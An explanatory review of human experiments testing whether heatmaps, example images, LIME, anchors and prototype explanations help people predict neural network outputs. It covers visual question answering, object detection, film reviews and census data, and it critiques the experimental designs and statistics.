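# Human experiments on whether examples and heatmaps help people predict what a neural network will do

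## What it means to predict a model, and how it is tested

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the millions of numbers used in that arithmetic, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. To explain a trained network, researchers usually either show inputs that strongly activate some part of it or mark the parts of one input that mattered most to its output. Both kinds of explanation can look convincing. Since 2018, researchers have also run experiments to test whether people who see such explanations predict the network's behaviour better than people who don't.

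A shopkeeper finds that an email filter has put a customer's order in the junk folder and wonders whether the next order will end up there too. The filter's maker adds a display that colours the words that counted most towards "junk". After reading a dozen coloured messages, the shopkeeper feels they understand the filter better, and they may be right. To test this, we could give the shopkeeper twenty new messages without colours and ask which ones the filter will junk, then give the same task to a neighbour who read the same dozen messages without colours. If the two do equally well, the colours did not help the shopkeeper predict what the filter would do.

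In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed tests of this kind. They criticized researchers for largely judging explanations by "you'll know it when you see it", which gives no way to compare methods. They argued that explanations are needed because nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system may fail, and explanations can help reveal the gaps.

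Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, among other tasks, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the model's output for one input and has to reason about a change. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted people to say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Because open-ended answers are hard to collect in bulk, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead edited the input themselves and asked what the model would do with the new version. One of their items is a film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which a network had classed as positive. The edited review opens with "Mostly just bothers", and the participant must say whether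 the classification stays the same. Both tasks measure simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

Neither task requires experts such as doctors or loan officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim placed both tasks midway between expensive trials in which experts do their real work and numerical scores that involve no people.

### How each explanation works

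An attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its influence on the output. An attribution drawn over an image is a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map.

The simplest heatmap uses gradients. For each pixel, it shows how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if that pixel changed very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes these derivatives for all pixels at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the absolute value of the derivative for each of a pixel's three colour values and keeps the largest. The derivative is a straight-line approximation to a highly curved function, so it holds only close to the image in question.

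Grad-CAM, a method from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. It applies to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the class score y over all positions in each map. That gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

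αₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, this grid is 14 by 14. When it is stretched over a photograph, it highlights a region but blurs finer details.

Occlusion tests which parts of an image affect a network's output, without using calculus. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball". The method takes a lot of computing time because the network must run again for every position of the square.

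Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output and work backwards, and each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ to neuron k, then its share of k's relevance is

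Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Say a neuron holds 6 units of relevance and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1. They receive 4 and 2. Had they contributed 4 and −1, they would receive 8 and −2, so an input that pulled against the trend ends up with a negative score. Either way the total stays at 6, and it stays constant through every layer down to the pixels. (The formula needs a patch for cases where the contributions cancel to zero.)

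LIME treats the model as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete words from a text at random, or grey out patches of an image, and run the model on each damaged copy. They then fit a small linear model g to the outputs f, choosing its weights to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z runs over the damaged copies, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the fit is best near the input being explained. The explanation consists of the weights of a few words or patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". It is therefore a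 spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A person who understands this has a fair chance of predicting the classifier's output on a new message from the header alone. LIME cannot explain some rules, such as labelling every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because no set of greyed-out patches can express them.

Other explanations consist of pictures or texts instead of scores. An exemplar is a real item from a dataset, and researchers often use exemplars to explain a single unit, meaning one neuron or one channel inside a network. To find exemplars for a channel, they run a large collection of images through the network, average the channel's feature map over positions to get one activation per image, and show the few images with the highest activations. The viewer has to work out what those images share, which can be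 hard. Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine strongest image patches for each feature map they examined. In one case, the nine seemed to have little in common until a further visualisation showed that the map responded to the grass in the background. The top images can also mislead by being too similar. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a channel whose nine strongest images all showed dog faces, although it also responded to flowers.

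Prototypes are exemplars that take part in the computation. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies 200 species of bird. It learns ten prototypes per species, each a list of numbers that stands for some part of a bird. A step in training replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training photograph of that species. Given a new photograph, the network compares every prototype with every patch in a 7-by-7 grid, keeps the closest match for each prototype and converts the distance into a similarity score. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match to one of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The network uses a weighted sum of all these scores to choose the species. These comparisons produce ProtoPNet's answer, whereas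 the gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME are used to explain a network afterwards and don't affect how it runs.

Feature visualisation does away with real images. A computer starts from random noise, or a blank image, and adjusts the pixels step by step until they activate a chosen unit strongly. In the notation of Yosinski and colleagues, the result is

x* = arg max over x of [ aᵢ(x) − R(x) ]

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on image x, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. Simonyan and colleagues had used a simple penalty for whole classes, a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues added others, among them a blur between steps to suppress fine-grained noise. Without any penalty the procedure tends to end in static that excites the unit and means nothing to a viewer. With a very strong one, it becomes hard to say which parts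 of the picture came from the unit and which from the penalty. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, makes the case for taking the trouble. Real photographs contain whatever happens to accompany the thing a unit responds to, and optimisation can separate the cause from its company. That is a claim about what people can learn from the pictures, so an experiment can check it.

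### What a fair test needs

People can predict quite a lot about a model without an explanation, because they know what dogs look like and can learn patterns in its behavior from a few of its outputs. An accuracy of 80% among people who saw heatmaps is therefore hard to interpret without results from a comparison group that saw the same images and model outputs but no heatmaps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) adds another group that sees a map of what stands out in the image, computed without reference to the model, in case an extra picture of any kind makes participants pay closer attention.

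A subtler problem is leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer. Suppose the test photograph contains a cat and a dog, and participants see it with a heatmap that highlights the cat. Almost anyone will predict "cat" and be right, without having learned how the network tells cats from dogs. LIME's display may even include the model's predicted probability. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution method that encodes only the model's answer; participants who saw it during the test would score perfectly. Forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim word it, allows leakage because participants receive an explanation together with the test input. The usual remedy, one of four controls that Hase and Bansal combined, is to explain some items and test people on others. This differs from real life, where users do get an explanation for the case in front of them, but they normally get the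 model's output too, which leaves nothing to predict. Counterfactual simulation also avoids leakage, because the explanation concerns the original input, whose output the participant already knows.

A participant's score also depends on how many of the test items the network gets right. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs with 75% accuracy, and a participant who doesn't know how it works predicts its answers by naming the animal in each photograph. If the test has 100 photographs and the network labels 75 of them correctly, the participant predicts those 75 and misses the other 25, scoring 75% without understanding the network at all. If the experimenters instead choose photographs so that the network is right on 50 and wrong on 50, the same participant scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

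Balancing the test set matters because people readily expect a model to answer as they would, a habit known as belief projection. It also makes real learning raise the score more. If an explanation taught someone to spot half of the network's mistakes without raising false alarms, their score would go from 75% to 87.5% on the ordinary set and from 50% to 75% on the balanced one. However, half of the items in a balanced test are errors, far more than the network makes in normal use, so a score of 70% does not mean that the person would foresee 70% of its everyday outputs. With two classes, naming the true label and guessing at random both score 50% on a balanced set. With ten equally common classes, naming the true label still scores 50%, but guessing scores about 10%. Colin and colleagues point out that one can always recast a larger problem as "this class or something else".

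Many experiments use two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of two options and guessing scores 50%. This format suits tests of single units particularly well, because a unit's activation is neither right nor wrong, so there are no model errors to balance. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) show participants a set of reference images, which are the explanation, and two query images. One query comes from the images that activate the unit most and the other from those that activate it least, and the participant picks the one that activates it strongly. Borowski and colleagues took the queries from the extremes to make the task about as easy as possible, because they wanted an upper bound on how much the explanation helps. They also ran the task without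 reference images to see how well people do with the queries alone.

### Liking is another matter

Doshi-Velez and Kim also listed a "binary forced choice", in which a person picks the better of two explanations. Like ratings, this measures what people think of explanations rather than whether they can predict the model. Hase and Bansal, for instance, asked participants to score explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system had reached its output, and kept those scores separate from the prediction test.

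A heatmap can easily look sensible without helping people predict the network's output. Suppose a network outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow in the picture, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. If a heatmap highlights the animal's face, most viewers will find it sensible and predict "husky" for a husky in the snow, but the network will output "wolf". A heatmap that highlights the snow looks like a malfunction, but viewers can learn the network's actual rule from it.

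Checks against human annotation have the same weakness. Selvaraju and colleagues test whether the hottest point of a heatmap falls on the object that people have marked in the image. This is a reasonable measure of how well a method locates objects, but in the snow example it would score the misleading heatmap higher than the accurate one.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models, calls for researchers to separate the criteria for a good explanation more clearly. It focuses on faithfulness, which is roughly how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Faithfulness alone isn't enough for prediction. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a complete list of the network's parameters, which leaves nothing out but which no one could use. To help people predict a model, an explanation has to be both faithful and simple enough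 to apply to a new case. When people predict poorly, their scores alone don't show which of the two was missing.

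## Two early tests of heatmaps: a question-answering model and an object recogniser

A model for visual question answering (VQA) takes a photograph and a question about it, such as "What room is this?", and returns a short answer. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people predict one of these models. The researchers recruited 280 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 28,000 predictions.

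The model picked every answer from a fixed list of 1,000. It got about 62% of questions right on the standard test, where people got 83%, and many of its mistakes followed patterns. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same study, describes some of them. When asked the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, the model tended to give one of the dominant colours, such as blue. It often answered "2" to questions that began with "How many". It also had no way to reject a question, so it would answer "What are the people doing?" even for a picture without people, usually with something people might plausibly do in that place. Someone who learned these patterns could predict a fair number of the model's answers.

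### Practice with the model's answers

Some participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly, which the researchers called failure prediction. Others did forward simulation in the strict sense, choosing the model's exact answer from a list of all 1,000 possible answers. Each participant was given one of seven questions and 100 images, the first 50 for training and the last 50 for testing. For failure prediction, the researchers used images about which someone had actually asked the question. For forward simulation, they picked images at random, so most were unrelated to the question, which brings out a model's odd behaviour.

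After each training image, participants with feedback learned whether the model had been right, or what it had answered, and saw a running score. The comparison group went through the same number of images but learned nothing about the model's answers. Nobody got feedback during the test.

| Task | Giving one fixed answer | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 58.29% (always "correct") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
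| Exact answer | 31.43% (the model's favourite answer to that question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Feedback therefore added 13.09 points in failure prediction and almost 30 in the exact-answer task. Part of the larger gain can be explained by participants learning which answers the model usually gives. People who have never seen its answers can't know that it responds to "What time is it?" with "daytime" and not a clock time. A participant who learned only the model's most common answer and repeated it 50 times would average 31.43%, ten points above the group without feedback. To gain the other twenty, people had to connect something in the images with the answers. For "How many people are there?", participants learned that the model was bad at detailed counting and relied on the rough layout of the scene.

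### Three aids that made no measurable difference

Other participants received one of three aids. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves. The second was a pair of attention maps, which use colour to show the weight the model gives each region of the image and each word of the question before it combines them. The third was a heatmap for the model's top answer, made with Grad-CAM, a method that later experiments tried on other image tasks.

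Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the aids under three conditions. Some people got feedback and saw the aid in both training and the test, some got feedback and saw the aid only in training, and others got no feedback and saw the aid only during the test. On both tasks, none of these groups differed significantly from people who had the same feedback but no aid.

This lack of improvement is surprising because an aid shown during the test can leak the answer. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the answer the participant has to guess, so the heatmap can be a strong hint.

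The researchers say in a footnote that when they tried the tasks themselves, they "found it easy to 'overfit' to the explanations and hallucinate patterns". To overfit is to draw a rule from coincidences in a small set of examples, and fifty images with a coloured map on each contain plenty of coincidences.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict the model's failures, which gives a rough measure of how much useful information the aids contained. A network that received only the five confidence values reached 61.43% accuracy, about three points better than always saying "correct", so the bar chart contained little useful information. A network that received the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap reached 73.14%, against 65% for one that received the question and a description of the image. The heatmaps therefore carried some information about failure, but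 the networks had tens of thousands of examples to learn it from. The human participants had 50, and they had already reached about 76% with feedback alone.

But the groups were small. In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues assigned two people to each question in each condition, or fourteen people per condition on each task. A 30-point effect is clear in groups of that size, but a five-point effect could easily go undetected. The researchers also judged the aids by whether the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, which can happen even when a direct test of the difference would be significant. I read the result as good evidence that the aids helped far less than feedback did, but only weak evidence that they did not help at all.

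The 2017 version also includes a test of example images. Fourteen further participants trained on montages, each a set of 4 to 16 images to which the model had given the same answer. During training, they guessed the model's answer correctly 68.7% of the time, against 49.3% for people who trained on single images. But they did worse on the test, which used single images for everyone, scoring 41.6% against 51.1%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suspect that looking for what a group of images has in common makes it harder to notice what matters in each one. The montage training also resembled the test less. The montage group's test score was still about twice that of people who received no feedback.

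### Maps that look right when the answer is wrong

One of the Mechanical Turk workers commented that the model could be looking "at the right spot" and still get the answer wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested this concern in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* by asking people to predict whether a newer VQA model would answer correctly. People predicted correctly 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% of the time with them.

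To find out why, they compared each map with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. The closer the match, the more often participants predicted that the model would answer correctly. But the average correlation with the human record was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so the match was little help in predicting whether the model would be right. In one example, the map correctly covers a dump truck, but the model calls it a "pickup".

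Ray and colleagues then added an "error map". They trained a separate network to predict when the VQA model would fail and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind that prediction. People who saw error maps together with improved attention maps reached about 60% accuracy. The paper's abstract reports a 30% improvement, but accuracy rose by roughly three percentage points. The error map also leaks some information about the test item, because it is based on another network's prediction for that item. That network was right about 70% of the time, so participants would probably have done better if they had seen its prediction instead of its heatmap.

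### Two studies with more favourable results

Two papers from 2020 seem to contradict Chandrasekaran and colleagues. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues had people watch a model answer four types of question, about actions, attributes, objects and counts. After every four answers, participants ranked the types by how well the model had handled them. The researchers correlated these rankings with the model's actual accuracy on each type. For an older model, the final correlation was 0.757 without attention maps and 0.805 with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.07). For a newer model, it rose from 0.611 to 0.921 with the maps.

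The second difference is large, though each group had only ten people. Participants ranked the question types after seeing the model's answers and never had to predict a new answer, so the task was not forward simulation. A person may learn that a model is worse at counting than at naming actions without being able to predict which counting questions it will get wrong.

The other paper comes closer to a real conflict. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) divided 90 people into six groups and asked them to predict whether a model would be right. After each prediction, everyone, including the control group, saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers. The groups with explanations predicted better when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001), but the difference was not significant when it was right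 (p = 0.061).

Those p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers ran their tests on more than 10,000 individual predictions, but these came from only 90 people, and one person's predictions tend to resemble each other. Some of the explanations also included labels and descriptions that humans had written for the images, so they gave participants information about more than the model. When the model was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful predicted less accurately, which fits what Ray and colleagues later found about maps that look right. Still, the study is a reason to take seriously the possibility that explanations help people foresee errors in particular.

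### Cats, horses and 12 examples

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used a simpler kind of model in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1 for each of 20 kinds of object. If the score for "horse" passed a set threshold, that counted as detecting a horse. The researchers kept the network's accuracy below the best of the time so that it would have weaknesses to discover.

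Sixty-four people with a technical background each saw 14 photographs. For each one, they predicted whether the network would detect a particular animal, which was a cat for seven photographs and a horse for the other seven. They earned an extra £0.50 for each correct prediction. Each photograph came with 12 similar images from the training set, labelled with the network's result. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. All participants saw the same examples.

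The experiment had a 2×2 design. Half of the participants saw a heatmap beside each example, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, and half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest scores. The two were varied independently, so some participants saw both and some saw neither. Participants never saw a heatmap for the photograph they had to judge, which rules out the leakage that was possible in the VQA study. It also makes the task harder, because people have to apply what they learn from one horse to another in a different pose.

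Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, and those without predicted 55.1% (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, that is an average of about 8.5 correct predictions per person instead of 7.7. The p-value is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and a slightly different sample might have given a value above it. The bar charts made no significant difference.

Both scores are lower than the 71.4% a participant would have got by answering "detected" every time. The network had reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (six correct detections and four false alarms) and missed it in the other four, though participants didn't know this. A participant who relied on belief projection, and just reported whether the photograph contained the animal, would have scored 42.9%, because only the six correct detections would have matched. Participants did lean towards belief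 projection, expecting the network to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%.

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy from heatmaps seems to have come on the network's errors, as it did in the study by Alipour and colleagues. Participants overall were 79.4% accurate on correct detections, 46.9% on false alarms and 36.7% on misses. Those who saw heatmaps scored 49.2% on false alarms and 43.8% on misses, so those who didn't must have scored about 45% and 30%. The two groups did equally well on correct detections. This evidence is weak because there were only four photographs of each type of error, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate outcomes.

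Other experiments give the hint some support. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. In several, heatmaps helped people judge a model's wrong outputs but had no effect or did harm when the model was right. One suggested reason is that a heatmap can remind people that a model may fail on an image they find easy. Müller also lists exceptions, including cases where the heatmaps for right and wrong outputs looked almost the same.

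### What participants noticed

Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants to name two or three features the network was sensitive to. They sorted the replies into features that a heatmap can point to, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general properties of the image, such as background, colour, lighting or blur. The first kind made up 83.9% of the replies from people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% of those from people who did not. For horses, the heatmap groups named the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and the background and colour less often.

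So the heatmaps changed what people thought about much more than they changed how well people predicted. One explanation is that participants overlooked things that mattered. If the network missed a horse because the picture was dark, a heatmap couldn't show this, because the darkness isn't confined to one group of pixels. But the figures are shares of all the features people named, so when one kind's share rises, the other's must fall. This would happen whether participants stopped thinking about lighting or just had more to say about legs. The researchers also didn't establish which features the network used, so participants may have been wrong to name some of the legs and tails.

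Knowing which feature the network uses may not be enough to predict its output. A participant who knows that legs count towards "horse" still can't tell how far the score will fall when a fence hides two of them, or whether the head will make up for it. The heatmaps for misses were especially unhelpful, since they usually highlighted very little. A person can see that the horse's head is out of the frame, but a heatmap can't show this because it only marks what is in the image.

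### What the control groups already knew

Both experiments mainly compared people who had seen the model's behaviour with people who had seen the same behaviour plus heatmaps. The VQA control group had made 50 predictions about a single question and learned the outcome of each. The control group for cats and horses had 12 labelled examples for every photograph. The comparisons therefore show what heatmaps add to experience with a model, not how much they help someone who knows nothing else about it. This is a stricter test and probably a more useful one, since most people who use a model see some of its outputs.

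Chandrasekaran and colleagues did include people who saw an aid during the test without any feedback, and found no benefit there either. But those participants had no chance to learn which kinds of map tend to go with a wrong answer, so they may not have known how to use the maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues had no group without examples, so we can't tell how much of their 55.1% reflects what people learned from the examples and how much they would have guessed anyway, or whether examples help more than heatmaps.

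The evidence that practice helps more comes from the VQA study, where the conditions suited practice unusually well. Each participant saw the same question 100 times, so the feedback on each prediction was directly relevant to the next. In daily use, people would ask such a model a different question each time, so they would learn less from 50 answers about how it would answer the next question.

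## Movie reviews and census records: five kinds of explanation compared

The experiments on photographs mostly tested heatmaps, so they don't show whether another kind of explanation would have helped more. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on two small networks. One classified single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with 81% accuracy. The other used census records, including marital status and working hours, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83% accuracy.

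The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. They excluded two for low scores on a screening test and one for finishing implausibly fast. Ten students took a second test with a different dataset and a different kind of explanation. In total, the study collected 2,166 predictions from 39 tests.

### The five explanations

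The first kind of explanation was LIME. Participants saw the five words or columns that its linear model selected, with their weights, a baseline and the total.

The second kind is a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed it because LIME's weights come with no sign of how far they apply. Someone who learns that "not" counted as positive in "This movie is not bad" may expect it to count as positive elsewhere, and be wrong. An anchor is a condition A that nearly fixes the output, whatever happens to the rest of the input:

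P( f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z ) ≥ 0.95

Here x is the original input, z is a random variation of it and f is the model. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of both "not" and "bad". If either word is missing, the rule gives no information.

For the third kind, prototypes, Hase and Bansal adapted the bird-identifying ProtoPNet to text and tables. Their network turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x), compares it with stored training examples p, and scores each class by its closest match:

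score for class c = max over prototypes p of c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²)

Participants saw the closest prototype and up to six words or columns that had contributed most to the match. This network produces its own explanations, so these participants were presumably predicting a different network from everyone else, though one with almost the same accuracy.

The decision-boundary method looks for a small change to the input that would flip the network's output. A program generates 10,000 variations of the input, keeps those the network classifies differently, and picks the one with the fewest edits. Participants saw the edits made one at a time, with the network's margin between the two classes after each edit. The fifth kind, a composite explanation, combined the other four.

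### Two rounds of prediction

In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the network's output but no explanation. They then predicted the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had, without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions on the same new inputs. Hase and Bansal took the change in score as the effect of the explanations.

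The counterfactual test had no separate study phase. Participants saw an input, its true label, the network's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the network's output for the edited version. They then repeated the set with an explanation of each original output. A program made the edits at random. In a census record it changed one to three columns, and in a review it swapped up to five words, where possible, for words that appear in similar contexts. Half of the edits changed the network's output.

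Hase and Bansal took four precautions. They kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs, so that the explanations could not give away the answers. Neither Chandrasekaran and colleagues' VQA study nor Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018) had done this. Hase and Bansal also measured how well people predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations. They write that no earlier study had such a baseline, which seems slightly unfair to the VQA study, where the comparison group got the same feedback without the aids. Finally, they balanced the inputs so that the network was right on half of those in each class, and they required participants to predict the network's output for every input.

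Forcing people to answer avoids a problem with how Ribeiro and colleagues scored their test of anchors. They used "human precision", the share of correct predictions among the inputs where a person felt confident. This measure favours rules that rarely apply. A person who answers two questions out of 20 and gets both right has a precision of 100%, but can't predict the model's output on the other 18.

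### Two gains and eighteen unclear results

Before seeing explanations, participants predicted 62.67% of outputs correctly for reviews and 70.74% for census records. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows how much accuracy changed after explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% interval. The first two columns divide the predictions by dataset, and the other two divide the same predictions by type of test.

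| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
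| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two changes in bold were significant. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.25 points (p = 0.014), with an interval from about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points (p = 0.032), with an interval from about 1 to 18. Hase and Bansal's conference slides show these as increases from 70.74% to 81.99% and from 63.13% to 72.66%. The best result for reviews was only 66.47%.

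LIME plausibly works better on tables than on reviews because every census record has the same columns. A weight for marital status in one record can therefore help people predict the model's output on the next, whereas a word that mattered in one review may not appear in the next ten. But the composite explanation also included LIME, and people who saw it gained only 0.33 points on census records. They may have had too much to read, or LIME's gain may have been partly luck.

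### "Pretty much sucks" and "bittersweet"

Hase and Bansal examined some review items to see how an explanation could help or fail. In one counterfactual item, the review that opens "Pretty much sucks" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the model's output stayed positive. Of six responses from people who saw LIME or prototypes, three were right before the explanation and five after.

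LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the baseline, and gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, so a reader could infer that the output would probably stay positive. The prototype was another lukewarm review: "*Murders by Numbers* isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget." The network had matched the two reviews partly on the word "but", which the edit also kept. Both explanations supported the correct prediction, though an improvement of two responses could easily be chance.

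The original sentence in the second item was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also classified as positive. The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and this time the output changed to negative. After participants saw explanations, only seven of 13 responses were right, and accuracy had not improved for any method.

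Here the anchor was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the network would almost always rate reviews like this one positive if they contained that word. The edit removed it, so the rule no longer applied. Hase and Bansal describe this as a failure to separate sufficient from necessary conditions. The word was enough for a positive output, but participants needed to know whether the network could reach one without it.

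LIME's explanation was misleading. It gave a baseline of 0.91 and listed five words, each with a weight between -0.04 and 0.04. The edit replaced three of these words. Even if all five had counted against the review, the total would have stayed above 0.7, which is comfortably positive, so a participant who added up the weights would have confidently predicted the wrong output.

The decision-boundary explanation did show a negative version of the sentence, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", but it's hard to say whether "teary" and "vibrant" are closer to that version or to the original. The edited sentences are also odd, since nobody writes "devoid events" in a review. Hase and Bansal accept this because a network will respond to strange inputs too, and they wanted to test all of its possible behaviour. But the odd sentences make the test a less direct guide to how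 well people would predict the network on ordinary reviews.

### How far to trust the two gains

With 20 comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, we should expect one false positive on average even if no explanation had any effect. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

and the chance of two or more would be about 0.26. They aren't independent, because each prediction counts once by dataset and again by type of test, so those two probabilities are rough. The expected number of false positives is still one.

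A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons, p must be below 0.0025, and neither gain comes close. This correction is strict, especially when comparisons overlap. But the threshold is still 0.005 if we count only the ten comparisons in one half of the table, and LIME's p of 0.014 is too high even for the 0.01 threshold we get by counting only the five for census records.

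The small number of participants is another concern. Hase and Bansal collected at least three full tests for each pairing of dataset and explanation, then assigned the remaining participants to the composite. The LIME result for census records therefore rests on 179 predictions from probably three or four students. To account for differences between people, the researchers resampled both participants and test items when they calculated the intervals, but with so few participants this method tends to make intervals too narrow.

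The explanations may still have been useful. All 18 non-significant intervals include a gain of six points, and 16 include a gain of ten. The heatmaps of cats and horses that Alqaraawi and colleagues tested raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Hase and Bansal also urge caution because the intervals are wide.

### Always in the same order

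Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the second round must come from the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that the same people always did the round without explanations first. By the second round, these participants had studied the examples twice and had already thought about every test item, so they might have improved even without explanations. Colin and colleagues also criticize showing participants the true labels during training, because people don't need the labels to learn what the network does and could be biased by them.

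The results give some idea of how much the order mattered. If practice alone raised scores a lot, forward scores should have risen, but the average of the five forward results, weighted by the number of predictions, is a change of −0.1 points. Practice could still have hidden some harm from the explanations, but there is no sign of a large benefit. All five counterfactual results are positive, with a weighted average of about +6 points. Participants may have done better because they could see the explanation while they predicted, or because they were seeing the same pairs of inputs for a second time. The significant result for prototypes is one of these five, so it could also be due to the second viewing. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much repetition alone raised scores.

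The same problem affects other papers that used the two-round design, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of language models. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023) repeated the forward test with 241 people from a university. Their network classified Amazon reviews by whether they were about chocolate bars. Participants studied 20 examples and predicted ten outputs, then studied the examples again with one of three kinds of explanation and predicted the same ten outputs again.

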